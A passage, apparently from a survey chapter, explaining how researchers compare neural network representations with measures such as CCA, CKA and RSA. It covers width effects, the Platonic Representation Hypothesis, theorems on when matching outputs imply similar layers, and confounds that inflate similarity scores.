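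The researchers compared the networks with projection-weighted CCA. In the early layers, every pair was about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on correct labels, even though both had learned the same labels for the same images.

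At the output layer, the result depended on the images used for the comparison. On the training images, the memorising networks gave nearly identical outputs, because each had learned the assigned labels. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels gave similar outputs. This is an early case of the choice of data changing the conclusion about the same models, since a comparison on training images alone would have made the memorising networks seem interchangeable.

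Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks of increasing width and found that wider networks were more alike. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. They suggested that CCA distance computed on training images might predict accuracy on new images without a separate validation set. But the wider networks were also more accurate, so we can't tell from the correlation whether similarity would predict accuracy among networks of equal width.

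Another experiment used 200 networks with the same architecture but different random initializations and learning rates. Clustering them by CCA distance produced five groups. An earlier study had grouped the same kind of networks by how quickly their accuracy fell as units were deleted, and its groups were almost the same. Because two such different methods agree, the groups are unlikely to be an artefact of CCA.

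Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA. As layers became wider, the scores between networks approached 1, sooner in early layers than in later ones. They also made networks deeper by repeating each layer two, four or eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that the extra layers were doing little. To check this without CKA, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as the similarity scores had suggested.

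Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith varied width and depth more systematically in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), again using linear CKA. Networks that were large relative to their training set contained many consecutive layers with almost the same representation, a pattern they called block structure. Networks of different sizes had similar representations outside the block, but inside it even two networks that differed only in their random initialization had dissimilar ones.

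In a 2022 follow-up, the same three researchers traced the block structure to a small group of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour. These images produced very large activations and so dominated the first principal component, to which CKA gives the most weight. The images responsible differed between networks trained from different random starts. The block structure, which had seemed to be a property of the layers, therefore depended partly on how they responded to a few of the inputs.

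Researchers can also train networks on different data and compare them on the same images. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and computed CKA on the test images of each collection. Early layers were similar across the two groups of networks, but later layers were not. Untrained networks scored much lower, so training, and not just the shared architecture, made the early layers similar. Using two test sets was unusual at the time, but it varied the inputs only a little, since both sets consist of small photographs of everyday things.

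### Changing the architecture and the training objective

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) used CKA to compare every layer of a vision transformer with every layer of a residual network on a fixed set of photographs. Roughly the lower half of the residual network resembled the lowest quarter of the transformer. One likely reason is that a transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image in its first layers, whereas a convolutional layer combines information only from small neighbourhoods, so the residual network needs many layers to cover the same distance. The transformer's final layers were not very similar to any layer of the residual network.

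Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, that a low similarity score between architectures is hard to interpret. They trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which read input one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, on each of three tasks. The networks varied in architecture (four types), activation function (two rules for turning a unit's summed input into its activation), size (three) and the strength of a penalty on large weights (four), with 30 random starts for each combination. In one task, the network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and had to keep reporting the latest signal in each stream.

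All the networks learned the tasks well, but SVCCA still grouped them by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. To see how the networks worked, the researchers found each one's fixed points, the states where it stays until a new signal arrives. Three streams with two possible values each have eight combinations, and a typical network stored each combination as a stable fixed point. These eight points were arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, with unstable points between them that directed the network's state from one stable point to another.

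Maheswaranathan's team compared these mechanisms by representing each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as connections. The graphs were very similar across architectures, so networks that SVCCA had put in separate groups were solving the memory task in much the same way. The team also found that some trained networks were more similar, by SVCCA, to an untrained network of the same architecture than to a trained network of a different one. In these cases, the score mostly reflects how the architecture shapes the network's activity rather than what the network has learned to do.

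In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Grigg and colleagues, supervised and self-supervised versions of one architecture were similar in the middle layers and diverged near the output. Lu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shekhar and co-authors in which vision models that shared a self-supervised objective tended to have similar representations even when their architectures differed. Architecture appeared to matter most in the recurrent networks and the training objective in the vision models, but the studies also differ in tasks, datasets and measures, and any of those could account for the contrast.

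### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

By 2024 there were many public image and text models to compare. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claimed that the representations of such models are converging. As models grow larger and learn from more data and more tasks, they come to represent inputs in the same way, according to the paper, even if they differ in architecture and objective and one is trained on images and another on text. The shared representation would be a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and texts as the shadows of one reality.

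The first experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured how well 78 vision models could be adapted to 19 image classification tasks. It also used mutual kNN with *k* = 10 to compare the models' representations of 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Models that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to one another than weak models did.

Of the 78 models, 49 were small residual networks, each trained on a different dataset, and many of those datasets consisted of artificial images. If most of the weak models came from this group, they may have differed from one another because their training data differed, not because weak models are generally diverse.

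The second experiment compared vision models with language models. These cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Row *i* of one representation matrix held a vision model's activations for image *i*, and row *i* of the other held a language model's activations for its caption. They again used mutual kNN with *k* = 10. For a photograph of a bridge, for example, they found the ten images closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten images had their own captions among the ten captions.

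They averaged the language model's activations over all tokens in each caption because they had found no strong signal using only the last token. They also limited extreme activations, which are common in transformers. They did not know which layers of the two models might agree, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also agreed more closely with language models. CLIP's image networks, which had learned from captions, agreed more closely with language models than vision models trained on images alone did, but this agreement fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

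The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

The trend also depended on the measure. Huh's team had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it takes into account exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. To examine the difference, they used CKNNA, which restricts CKA to near neighbours. The trend was unclear with all 1,024 items included, but became steadily more pronounced as they reduced the number of neighbours.

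This supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis, that stronger models are more alike in which items they place close together. The evidence that they are more alike in their overall arrangement of items is much weaker. The researchers also chose mutual kNN after seeing a weak trend with CKA, which is a reason to confirm the result on data they had not used. However, most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of the 78 vision models in much the same order.

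Later work has questioned other parts of the design. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that reporting only the best pair of layers hides where in the networks the agreement arises. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) notes that all earlier demonstrations matched each image with a single caption. When it compared several images for the same caption, the images people preferred were closer to the language model's representation of that caption. This suggests that the agreement extends to some fairly fine distinctions.

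In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with newer language models and found that the rise in agreement levels off. The rise also shrank when they added far more images and captions, but they needed no new inputs to find that it levels off. Huh and colleagues had observed a trend over the models of their time, and such a trend can end when newer models arrive.

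### Proposed causes of convergence

Huh and colleagues offered three reasons why models might converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many tasks. Larger networks can express more functions and are more likely to find the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated ones.

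They also described an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and that both images and captions record every event without losing anything. A network learns by contrast: it has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the dot product of two observations' representations becomes

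f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs overall. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance.

Since each image and each caption corresponds to exactly one event, the probabilities are the same for both. An image network and a text network trained this way therefore have the same table of dot products, up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be exactly 1.

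As a small check on real data, the researchers built a map of colours by counting which ones appear near each other in CIFAR-10 images. It resembled their map from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Colour is a favourable case for finding such a resemblance, since both people's descriptions and the pixels of photographs carry information about it.

Most captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption of lossless recording therefore fails in practice, and they expected the information shared by the two inputs to limit agreement. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were longer. The models were the same throughout the test, so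 the score depended on the captions as well as on the models' capability.

They also cautioned that a system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, may do best with a representation that other systems have no use for. They added that researchers tend to build models that imitate human reasoning and run well on the same hardware, so some of the similarity may come from these habits rather than from the world.

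*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a convergence theorem for another kind of training. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of inputs that its designer treats as two views of the same thing. If the image pairs and the text pairs relate the same states of the world, an image network and a text network trained separately should learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem requires a particular safeguard against the trivial solution of giving every input the same representation.

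The paper tested the idea by training a text JEPA with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. The model reached an alignment score of 0.184 with a vision model. Qwen2.5-72B, the best language model in the comparison, reached 0.154 despite being more than 600 times larger. Training on text about images is not enough by itself to explain the advantage, because CLIP's text network also learned from captions and reached only 0.124. The result suggests that the choice of training pairs can matter more than size, at least on the two benchmarks used.

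### Language models at similar depths

Comparisons among language models don't require matching images with captions, because every model can take the same text as input. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein compared the nearest neighbours of texts in 24 openly available language models. The neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model but were roughly the same at corresponding depths in different models. For example, a layer a third of the way up one model tended to match a layer about a third of the way up another, even when the models had different numbers of layers.

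Because a text's neighbours change with depth, a match between models at a particular depth suggests that they process text in a similar sequence of stages. If every layer of every model had the same neighbours, the agreement might only reflect obvious features of the texts, such as shared words. A researcher who pairs layers by number, or looks only at final layers, could miss similarities between models.

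The sequence of stages may have a general cause. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. They prove a version of this for networks with little spare capacity. Under the theorem's conditions, if two such networks match at the last layer, up to an invertible linear change and a shift, they also match at every earlier layer.

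A second theorem concerns individual units. Suppose two networks match in this way, exactly, at two neighbouring layers. Then many units in the earlier layer must also correspond one to one, apart from their scale:

share of units that match ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in that layer of the first network, and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which a network of that architecture could solve the task. If a task needs 90 such units and the layer has 100, at least 90% of the layer's units must have a counterpart. If the layer has 512 units, the guaranteed share falls to about 18%.

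A common type of unit outputs zero for any negative total input and passes positive totals on unchanged, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear change can't remove a kink, so the next layers can match only if the kinks, and therefore the units, line up across the two networks. The elephant-shaped solution of Braun and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the units in their networks are linear and have no kinks.

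Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. That conclusion may be too strong for trained networks, most of which have far more units than they need. The theory also doesn't explain why wider networks are more alike, as Morcos and Kornblith each found, because its guarantee weakens as layers get wider.

The theorem also depends on the inputs. A unit of this type counts towards m only if its total is above zero for some inputs in the data and below zero for others. In the driving example, the headlight units' totals would stay on one side of zero for every daytime photograph, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about those units.

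## What theory says a similarity score can imply

Two models can agree exactly on every input in a comparison and still differ without limit on all others. Take any model f and any comparison data x₁, …, xₙ, and define a second model by

g(x) = f(x) + c · ‖x − x₁‖² · ‖x − x₂‖² · … · ‖x − xₙ‖²

where c is any list of numbers as long as f(x). On each comparison input one of the factors is zero, so f and g have the same representation matrix and every similarity measure gives its best score. On any other input, a large enough c makes the difference as big as we like. More comparison data would not help, because the construction works for any finite number of inputs.

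Nobody would arrive at g by training, but ruling it out requires an assumption about either the models or the sampling. If both models are linear maps of *d* input coordinates, for example, their values on *d* linearly independent inputs determine them everywhere. If the models can be nonlinear, random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose two models are chosen beforehand and give the same answer on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from some population. If they disagreed on more than 0.3% of that population, the chance of this result would be below 5%, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the population sampled, and in the driving example the night scenes could all fall within the remaining 0.3%.

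### What a score implies for linear decoders

A similarity score has a fairly exact meaning on the data used for the comparison. People often fit a linear decoder to a layer, which predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the layer's units. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and one version of CCA measure how well the decoders of two models agree.

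Let z hold one target value for each of the *n* inputs. For the first model, choose the weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards decoded values Xw that match the target. The second is a penalty whose form the researcher chooses through the matrix G. Doing the same for Y gives weights v and decoded values Yv. The dot product of Xw and Yv measures their agreement. Harvey and co-authors averaged this over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs, and rescaled it so that the maximum is 1. The result is linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the average squared canonical correlation if it is on the size of the decoded values.

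This explains why small principal components affect CKA so little. A decoder needs large weights to read out a direction along which the activations barely vary, and the penalty behind CKA discourages large weights.

A high average can hide complete failure on a particular target. In the earlier linear example, where only f keeps the second coordinate, CKA was 0.99995 on the inputs (±10, 0) and (0, ±1). If the target is the second coordinate, an unpenalised decoder recovers it perfectly from f, while the best decoder for g outputs zero for every input. Random targets are also unlike real tasks, since they can give two nearly identical photographs unrelated values. A researcher who knows what the models are for can instead compare decoders on targets of practical interest, an option Harvey and colleagues also raise.

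If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average disagreement between their decoders must be small too. But a small average disagreement does not imply a small Procrustes distance, which can still be large when the difference between the models is spread thinly over many dimensions.

*Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) compares two models by how well we could tell which one a set of values was decoded from, if the decoder weights were drawn at random and we saw only the decoded values. For normally distributed weights, the result depends only on the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, as CKA does. On networks trained on ImageNet, the measure broadly agreed with existing ones but was more stringent, and it varied less from one random sample of images to another.

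These results all concern linear decoders fitted and compared on the same inputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* uses a broader definition, under which two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input, in whatever form. A unit that outputs x and a unit that outputs x³ are then equivalent, although linear decoders fitted to them will generally disagree. Neither approach shows whether the network uses the information.

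### Same outputs, different hidden layers

How a network uses its hidden layer depends on the weights that follow. For example, suppose two linear networks, A and B, both output x₁, the first coordinate of their input. A's hidden layer is (x₁, 0) and B's is (x₁, 50x₂). Both networks give the first hidden unit a weight of one and the second a weight of zero, so their outputs are identical on every input. But if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the linear CKA between the hidden layers is 0.0004.

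Two networks can have identical representations at one layer and still produce different outputs. If their first-layer weights are the same, their CKA at that layer is 1 on any data, yet one network could classify a bird's species and the other its colour.

Braun and colleagues worked out every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks. They divided the directions in input space into those the task needs, those that vary in the training data but don't matter to the task, and those that never vary in the training data. Changing the weights on the directions that never vary doesn't affect what the network computes on the training data, so those weights can take any value. Two ordinary networks, with no contrived formula like the one for g, can therefore match on every training input but differ on an input that varies in a new direction.

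Some solutions keep the hidden activity and the output weights as small as possible, and others do the same for the two sets of weights. Within each of these groups, the training data completely determine the table of similarities between inputs, but the remaining, unconstrained solutions can have almost any table. In simulations, Braun's team moved networks at random among solutions to the same task. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever a pair included an unconstrained network. The team also predicted one hidden layer from another by linear regression, and the fit depended mainly on which kinds of solution they paired and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

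Braun and co-authors proved that, in their setting, requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushes networks towards the constrained solutions, but requiring accuracy on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Networks A and B show why weight noise matters. If each output weight has a small random error, the error in network A reaches the output only through x₁. In network B the second unit also multiplies an error by 50x₂, so the expected squared error is about 2,500 times as large. Training that favours small weights, or solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, could therefore be one reason why separately trained networks resemble each other.

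Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. The same team trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. Because this took deliberate optimisation, the result shows that such networks can exist, but not whether training tends to find them.

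### When matching outputs fix the last layer

Network B could store anything in its second hidden unit because its output ignored that unit. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models in which this freedom disappears. These models assign a probability to each possible output y, such as a category or the next word fragment:

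p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / [sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all outputs y′]

Here f(x) is the last-layer representation of the input x, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M weights for output y. Ordinary classifiers, BERT and language models like GPT-2 all have this form.

The probabilities depend on f and g only through their dot products. Replacing f(x) by Af(x) and g(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), for any invertible matrix A, therefore leaves every probability unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every g(y), because the extra factor cancels. Earlier work had proved that no other changes preserve the probabilities if the representations f(x) and the weights g(y) each vary in all M dimensions, a condition called diversity. Under that condition, if two models give every output the same probability on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer representations into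 the other's.

Even in this ideal case, then, CCA would be 1 but CKA could be much lower.

Diversity also requires more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs, which are word fragments, and on the order of a thousand dimensions, so it can easily meet the condition. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 categories and 2,048 units in its last layer cannot meet it.

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so what practitioners need is a version for outputs that nearly match. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

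KL = sum over outputs y of p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ], averaged over inputs

Suppose one model gives a photograph the probabilities 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018, because each class's term is weighted by that class's probability. But the first model gives dog nine times the probability of truck and the second does the reverse, so they place the photograph differently in relation to dogs and trucks.

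Nielsen and colleagues proved that, however small a KL divergence we choose, there are pairs of models that achieve it even though no linear transformation brings their representations close together. In the proof, each category has a cluster of representations, and the second model arranges the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the weight vectors g(y) makes both models more certain of their top category, so the divergence shrinks while the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar representations.

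A guarantee needs a distance in which unlikely outputs count as well. The one Nielsen's team proposed works with rescaled log probabilities. It measures how much the difference between two models varies across inputs, and also how much it varies across outputs, and is essentially the largest of these variations. If this distance is at most ε, then

dissimilarity of the representations ≤ 2Mε

where dissimilarity is 1 minus the average covariance between the best-matched directions of the two models, after rescaling. The theorem has three conditions:

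- A stronger form of diversity must hold for a chosen set of inputs and for all outputs but one.
- The relative probabilities of the outputs must change from input to input.
- The covariance matrices of the representations and of the output weights must be invertible.

The bound says something only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

The accompanying experiments support the mechanism more than the bound. Nielsen and co-authors repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, far from zero, so this pair does not show that networks with nearly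 identical outputs can have different representations. The bound was also uninformative for these networks. Two dimensions force the ten clusters into a tight arrangement that a normal ResNet-18 would not need.

On a synthetic task, with twenty random starts at each of five widths, wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. This fits what Morcos and Kornblith had each found about width.

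### Theories that predict convergence

These results don't rule out very different networks, so if trained networks do end up alike, something about the tasks or the training must make them so. In their contravariance argument, Yamins and Nayebi attribute the similarity to the task, because a network with no spare units has few ways to solve a hard task. As evidence, they cite experiments in which networks like AlexNet, trained from different random starts, were close to linearly related just before each nonlinear step and less so just after it.

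Their exact theorem allows exceptions, such as networks containing layers that cancel each other out. These make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings, but training does not pick weights uniformly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions. They also prove an approximate version for networks that only nearly match at the last layer, but there the mismatch can grow at each step back towards the input. If it could double at every layer, ten layers would multiply the squared mismatch by about a million, and the guarantee would be useless. They have not calculated the actual growth rates.

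The argument also doesn't guarantee a high CKA. For example, one layer might have 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a second layer might have the same units, except that one of them appears 1,000 times. Every unit has a counterpart in the other layer, and a linear map predicts either layer exactly from the other, but their linear CKA is 0.11. Yamins and Nayebi show that such duplication can dominate both RSA and CKA, and they propose removing it before comparing layers. This is another reason to think the choice of measure may matter even for hard tasks.

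Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, look for the cause in the training data. In their model, two identical two-layer linear networks learn the same rule, y = w · x + noise, from separate datasets. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise, and α is the number of training examples per input coordinate. After training, the correlation ρ between what the two hidden layers have learned is

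ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

Putting in some values shows how the correlation behaves:

| Training examples per input coordinate (α) | ρ at SNR = 1 | ρ at SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The networks always become more similar as the data get cleaner, but adding data can make them less similar. Similarity is lowest at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. An exact fit there requires large weights that mostly reflect the noise, which differs between the two datasets.

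To compare the hidden layers, Umar and Laio measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are near it in the other. In simulations with a nonlinear network, this score also fell near the threshold, though not to zero. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with random labels as the noise. But the two networks in each pair started from the same weights, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons real networks differ. Accuracy predicted similarity poorly in all of these settings. With enough data, linear networks trained at different noise levels had the same error on new inputs but were not equally similar to each other.

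### Assumptions that large deployed models break

The identifiability theorem is hard to apply to large language models, although they have the softmax form that Nielsen's team studied and probably satisfy diversity. It covers only models with the same set of outputs and number of dimensions, while language models from different developers usually divide text into different word fragments and have layers of different widths. It is also limited to the last layer, and extending it to earlier ones is an open problem. The bound for nearly matching outputs is even harder to apply. In most sentences only a few continuations are plausible, so nearly all outputs have tiny probabilities, and training does little to make two models agree on them.

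It is unknown whether large models have few spare units, as contravariance requires. Yamins and Nayebi argue that most units in a layer may well be needed, because larger models keep improving at their task. They suggest testing this by removing units or retraining with narrower layers. Transformers pose a further difficulty because researchers often record activations from the residual stream, a running total like the one in a ResNet. The theory predicts that individual units will match inside the layers. In the residual stream, it predicts a match only up to a linear transformation and a shift, so a low CKA there would not be evidence against the theory.

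Umar and Laio assume that each network fits its own independent dataset as well as it can, and that the inputs in both datasets vary along the same directions. But large models are trained on many of the same public web pages, so their datasets overlap, and developers usually stop training long before a model has fitted all its text.

The sampling guarantee at the start of this section needs no assumption about architecture or training, so it is the easiest to use with a commercial model. But it needs random samples from the inputs the model will receive. A company can sample last month's requests, but users bring new topics and languages, and some deliberately write inputs unlike anything in the sample.

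## Tests on cases where the right answer is known

Researchers can test a similarity measure on networks they already know to be alike or different. They may know this because they built the networks to use different image features, or because they measured how differently the networks behave. The layer-matching check by Kornblith and colleagues was an early test of this kind. Later tests have been more demanding, and some show that a measure can be right about two networks on one set of images and wrong about them on another.

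### High scores for systems that work differently

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with two systems simple enough to write as formulas. Each input is a point with two coordinates. The similarity of two inputs depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other.

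The researchers drew 100 points in two clusters, standing for birds and bicycles, with centres at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate birds from bicycles and their tables of similarities correlate strongly. For dogs and airplanes, the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the distance-based system separates these clusters, so the correlation is low.

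Dujmović's team calls the high score on birds and bicycles a mimic effect, in which two systems that work differently get a high score because the features they use happen to vary together in the chosen inputs. They call the drop in the score on dogs and airplanes a modulation effect, since the systems stayed the same and only the inputs changed.

They then produced both effects in image networks:

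1. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and recorded the activations of its last convolutional layer for 100 test images per category.
2. They calculated the median distance between the activations for each pair of categories.
3. They chose ten pixel positions, one per category, so that the distances between positions followed the distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. If the network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel was near the dog pixel.
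4. They added one pixel at the matching position to every image and trained another VGG-16 on the altered images.
5. They compared the two networks with RSA, on test images with and without the added pixel.

Accuracy showed that the networks used different features. The normally trained network did equally well with and without the pixel, while the other network classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it. But on images with the pixel, the RSA score between them was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was low on images without the pixel.

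The team also trained networks with pixel positions that were unrelated to the normal network's distances or reversed them. These networks relied on the pixel just as much, but their RSA scores with the normal network were much lower, even on images with the pixel. The high score therefore came from the positions of the pixels.

Copying the layout from the network they were trying to match could have built in this result, so the researchers repeated the experiment without doing so, using the 92 pictures from the study of human and monkey visual cortex by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. They placed the pixels by category alone, with those for animate things near one another and those for faces near other faces. A network that relied on these pixels matched the human brain recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. The score was significantly lower when the pixels were placed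 at random. Colour or texture could have the same effect in ordinary photographs if animals resemble one another in these respects more than they resemble objects.

In each of these cases, RSA correctly found that the systems had similar tables of distances on the chosen images. Someone who thinks a representation consists only of such distances could accept the score, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the systems use the same features. The experiments don't show that confounds like these explain published similarities between networks and brains. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the datasets in use probably do contain such confounds, and that researchers should alter images to remove them.

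### Similarity that the inputs already had

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identified a more general source of high scores. Two nearly identical photographs usually produce similar activations in an early layer, whatever the network's weights. Each network's table of similarities therefore resembles the table for the raw inputs, so the two networks' tables also resemble each other.

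In one test, two random networks were each made by adding strong random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, linear CKA between the first layers of these networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, although those two should have had more in common.

Their correction subtracts the part of each table that the inputs can explain. If K is a network's table of similarities and K₀ is the table for the raw inputs, the corrected table is

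K − αK₀, with α = (sum of K₀ × K over all pairs) / (sum of K₀² over all pairs)

This α makes αK₀ fit K as closely as possible. The researcher then compares the corrected tables in the usual way. CKA needs an extra step. A corrected table may no longer be a possible table of dot products, so Cui's team replaces it with a nearby table that is.

Suppose three pairs of photographs have raw similarities of 2, 1 and 0. One network gives them similarities of 2.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives 1.9, 1.2 and −0.4. The cosine between the two networks' lists is 0.93, mainly because both lists are close to the raw similarities. The multiple of the raw similarities that best fits each list is 1.06 for the first network and 1.00 for the second. Subtracting these multiples leaves 0.08, −0.16 and 0.40 for the first and −0.10, 0.20 and −0.40 for the second. The cosine between these remainders is close to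 −1, because the networks changed the raw similarities in opposite directions.

With the correction, CKA between the random networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and between the trained networks from 0.95 to 0.72, which put the pairs in the expected order. Cui and colleagues also ran several larger tests:

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs scoring clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
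| Share of cases in which the less noisy of two networks scored clearly closer to the original, over 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of image styles | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The largest change was in the language test. The researchers took a multilingual model, whose training data contained more English than any other language, and trained copies of it further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the copies trained on languages less like English to differ more from the original. CKA scores tended to suggest the reverse. The researchers had compared each copy with the original on sentences in the copy's own language, so the scores mixed differences between the models with differences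 between the test sentences. The correction removed much of this effect, though a rank correlation over four languages is weak evidence.

On corrupted images, the correction hardly changed how well CKA predicted differences in accuracy. It helped mostly in early layers, and in the later blocks of ResNet-18, neither version distinguished trained pairs from random ones. Cui and colleagues expect the two versions to lead to similar conclusions when all comparisons use one dataset, so most of the model-centric studies described earlier probably don't need the correction.

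The correction would probably not have exposed the networks that relied on a pixel. One added pixel barely changes the raw similarity between two photographs, so subtracting K₀ would leave the pixel's influence in place. Subtracting K₀ may also be wrong for some purposes. Two random networks that preserve the arrangement of their inputs are alike in that respect, and a neuroscientist studying how faithfully a brain area preserves its input would want to count that similarity.

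### A few inputs that decide the score

A few inputs can determine the result even when the inputs as a whole cause no trouble. The block structure in large networks, described earlier, was an example. In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith called the few images behind it "dominant datapoints" and used synthetic images to confirm that simple visual properties were responsible. The block structure appeared early in training, but the images that dominated it kept changing.

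The effect can be strong. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, and a researcher uses 1,000 inputs. A typical input then lies at a distance of about 10 from the average. If the researcher copies the model and moves one input in the copy from near the average to a distance of 300, linear CKA between the two models falls from 1 to about 0.11, although the other 999 inputs stay where they were.

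An outlier can also make unrelated models look alike. Two unrelated models of the same size would have a CKA of about 0.09. If both models place the same single input at a distance of 300, CKA rises to about 0.97.

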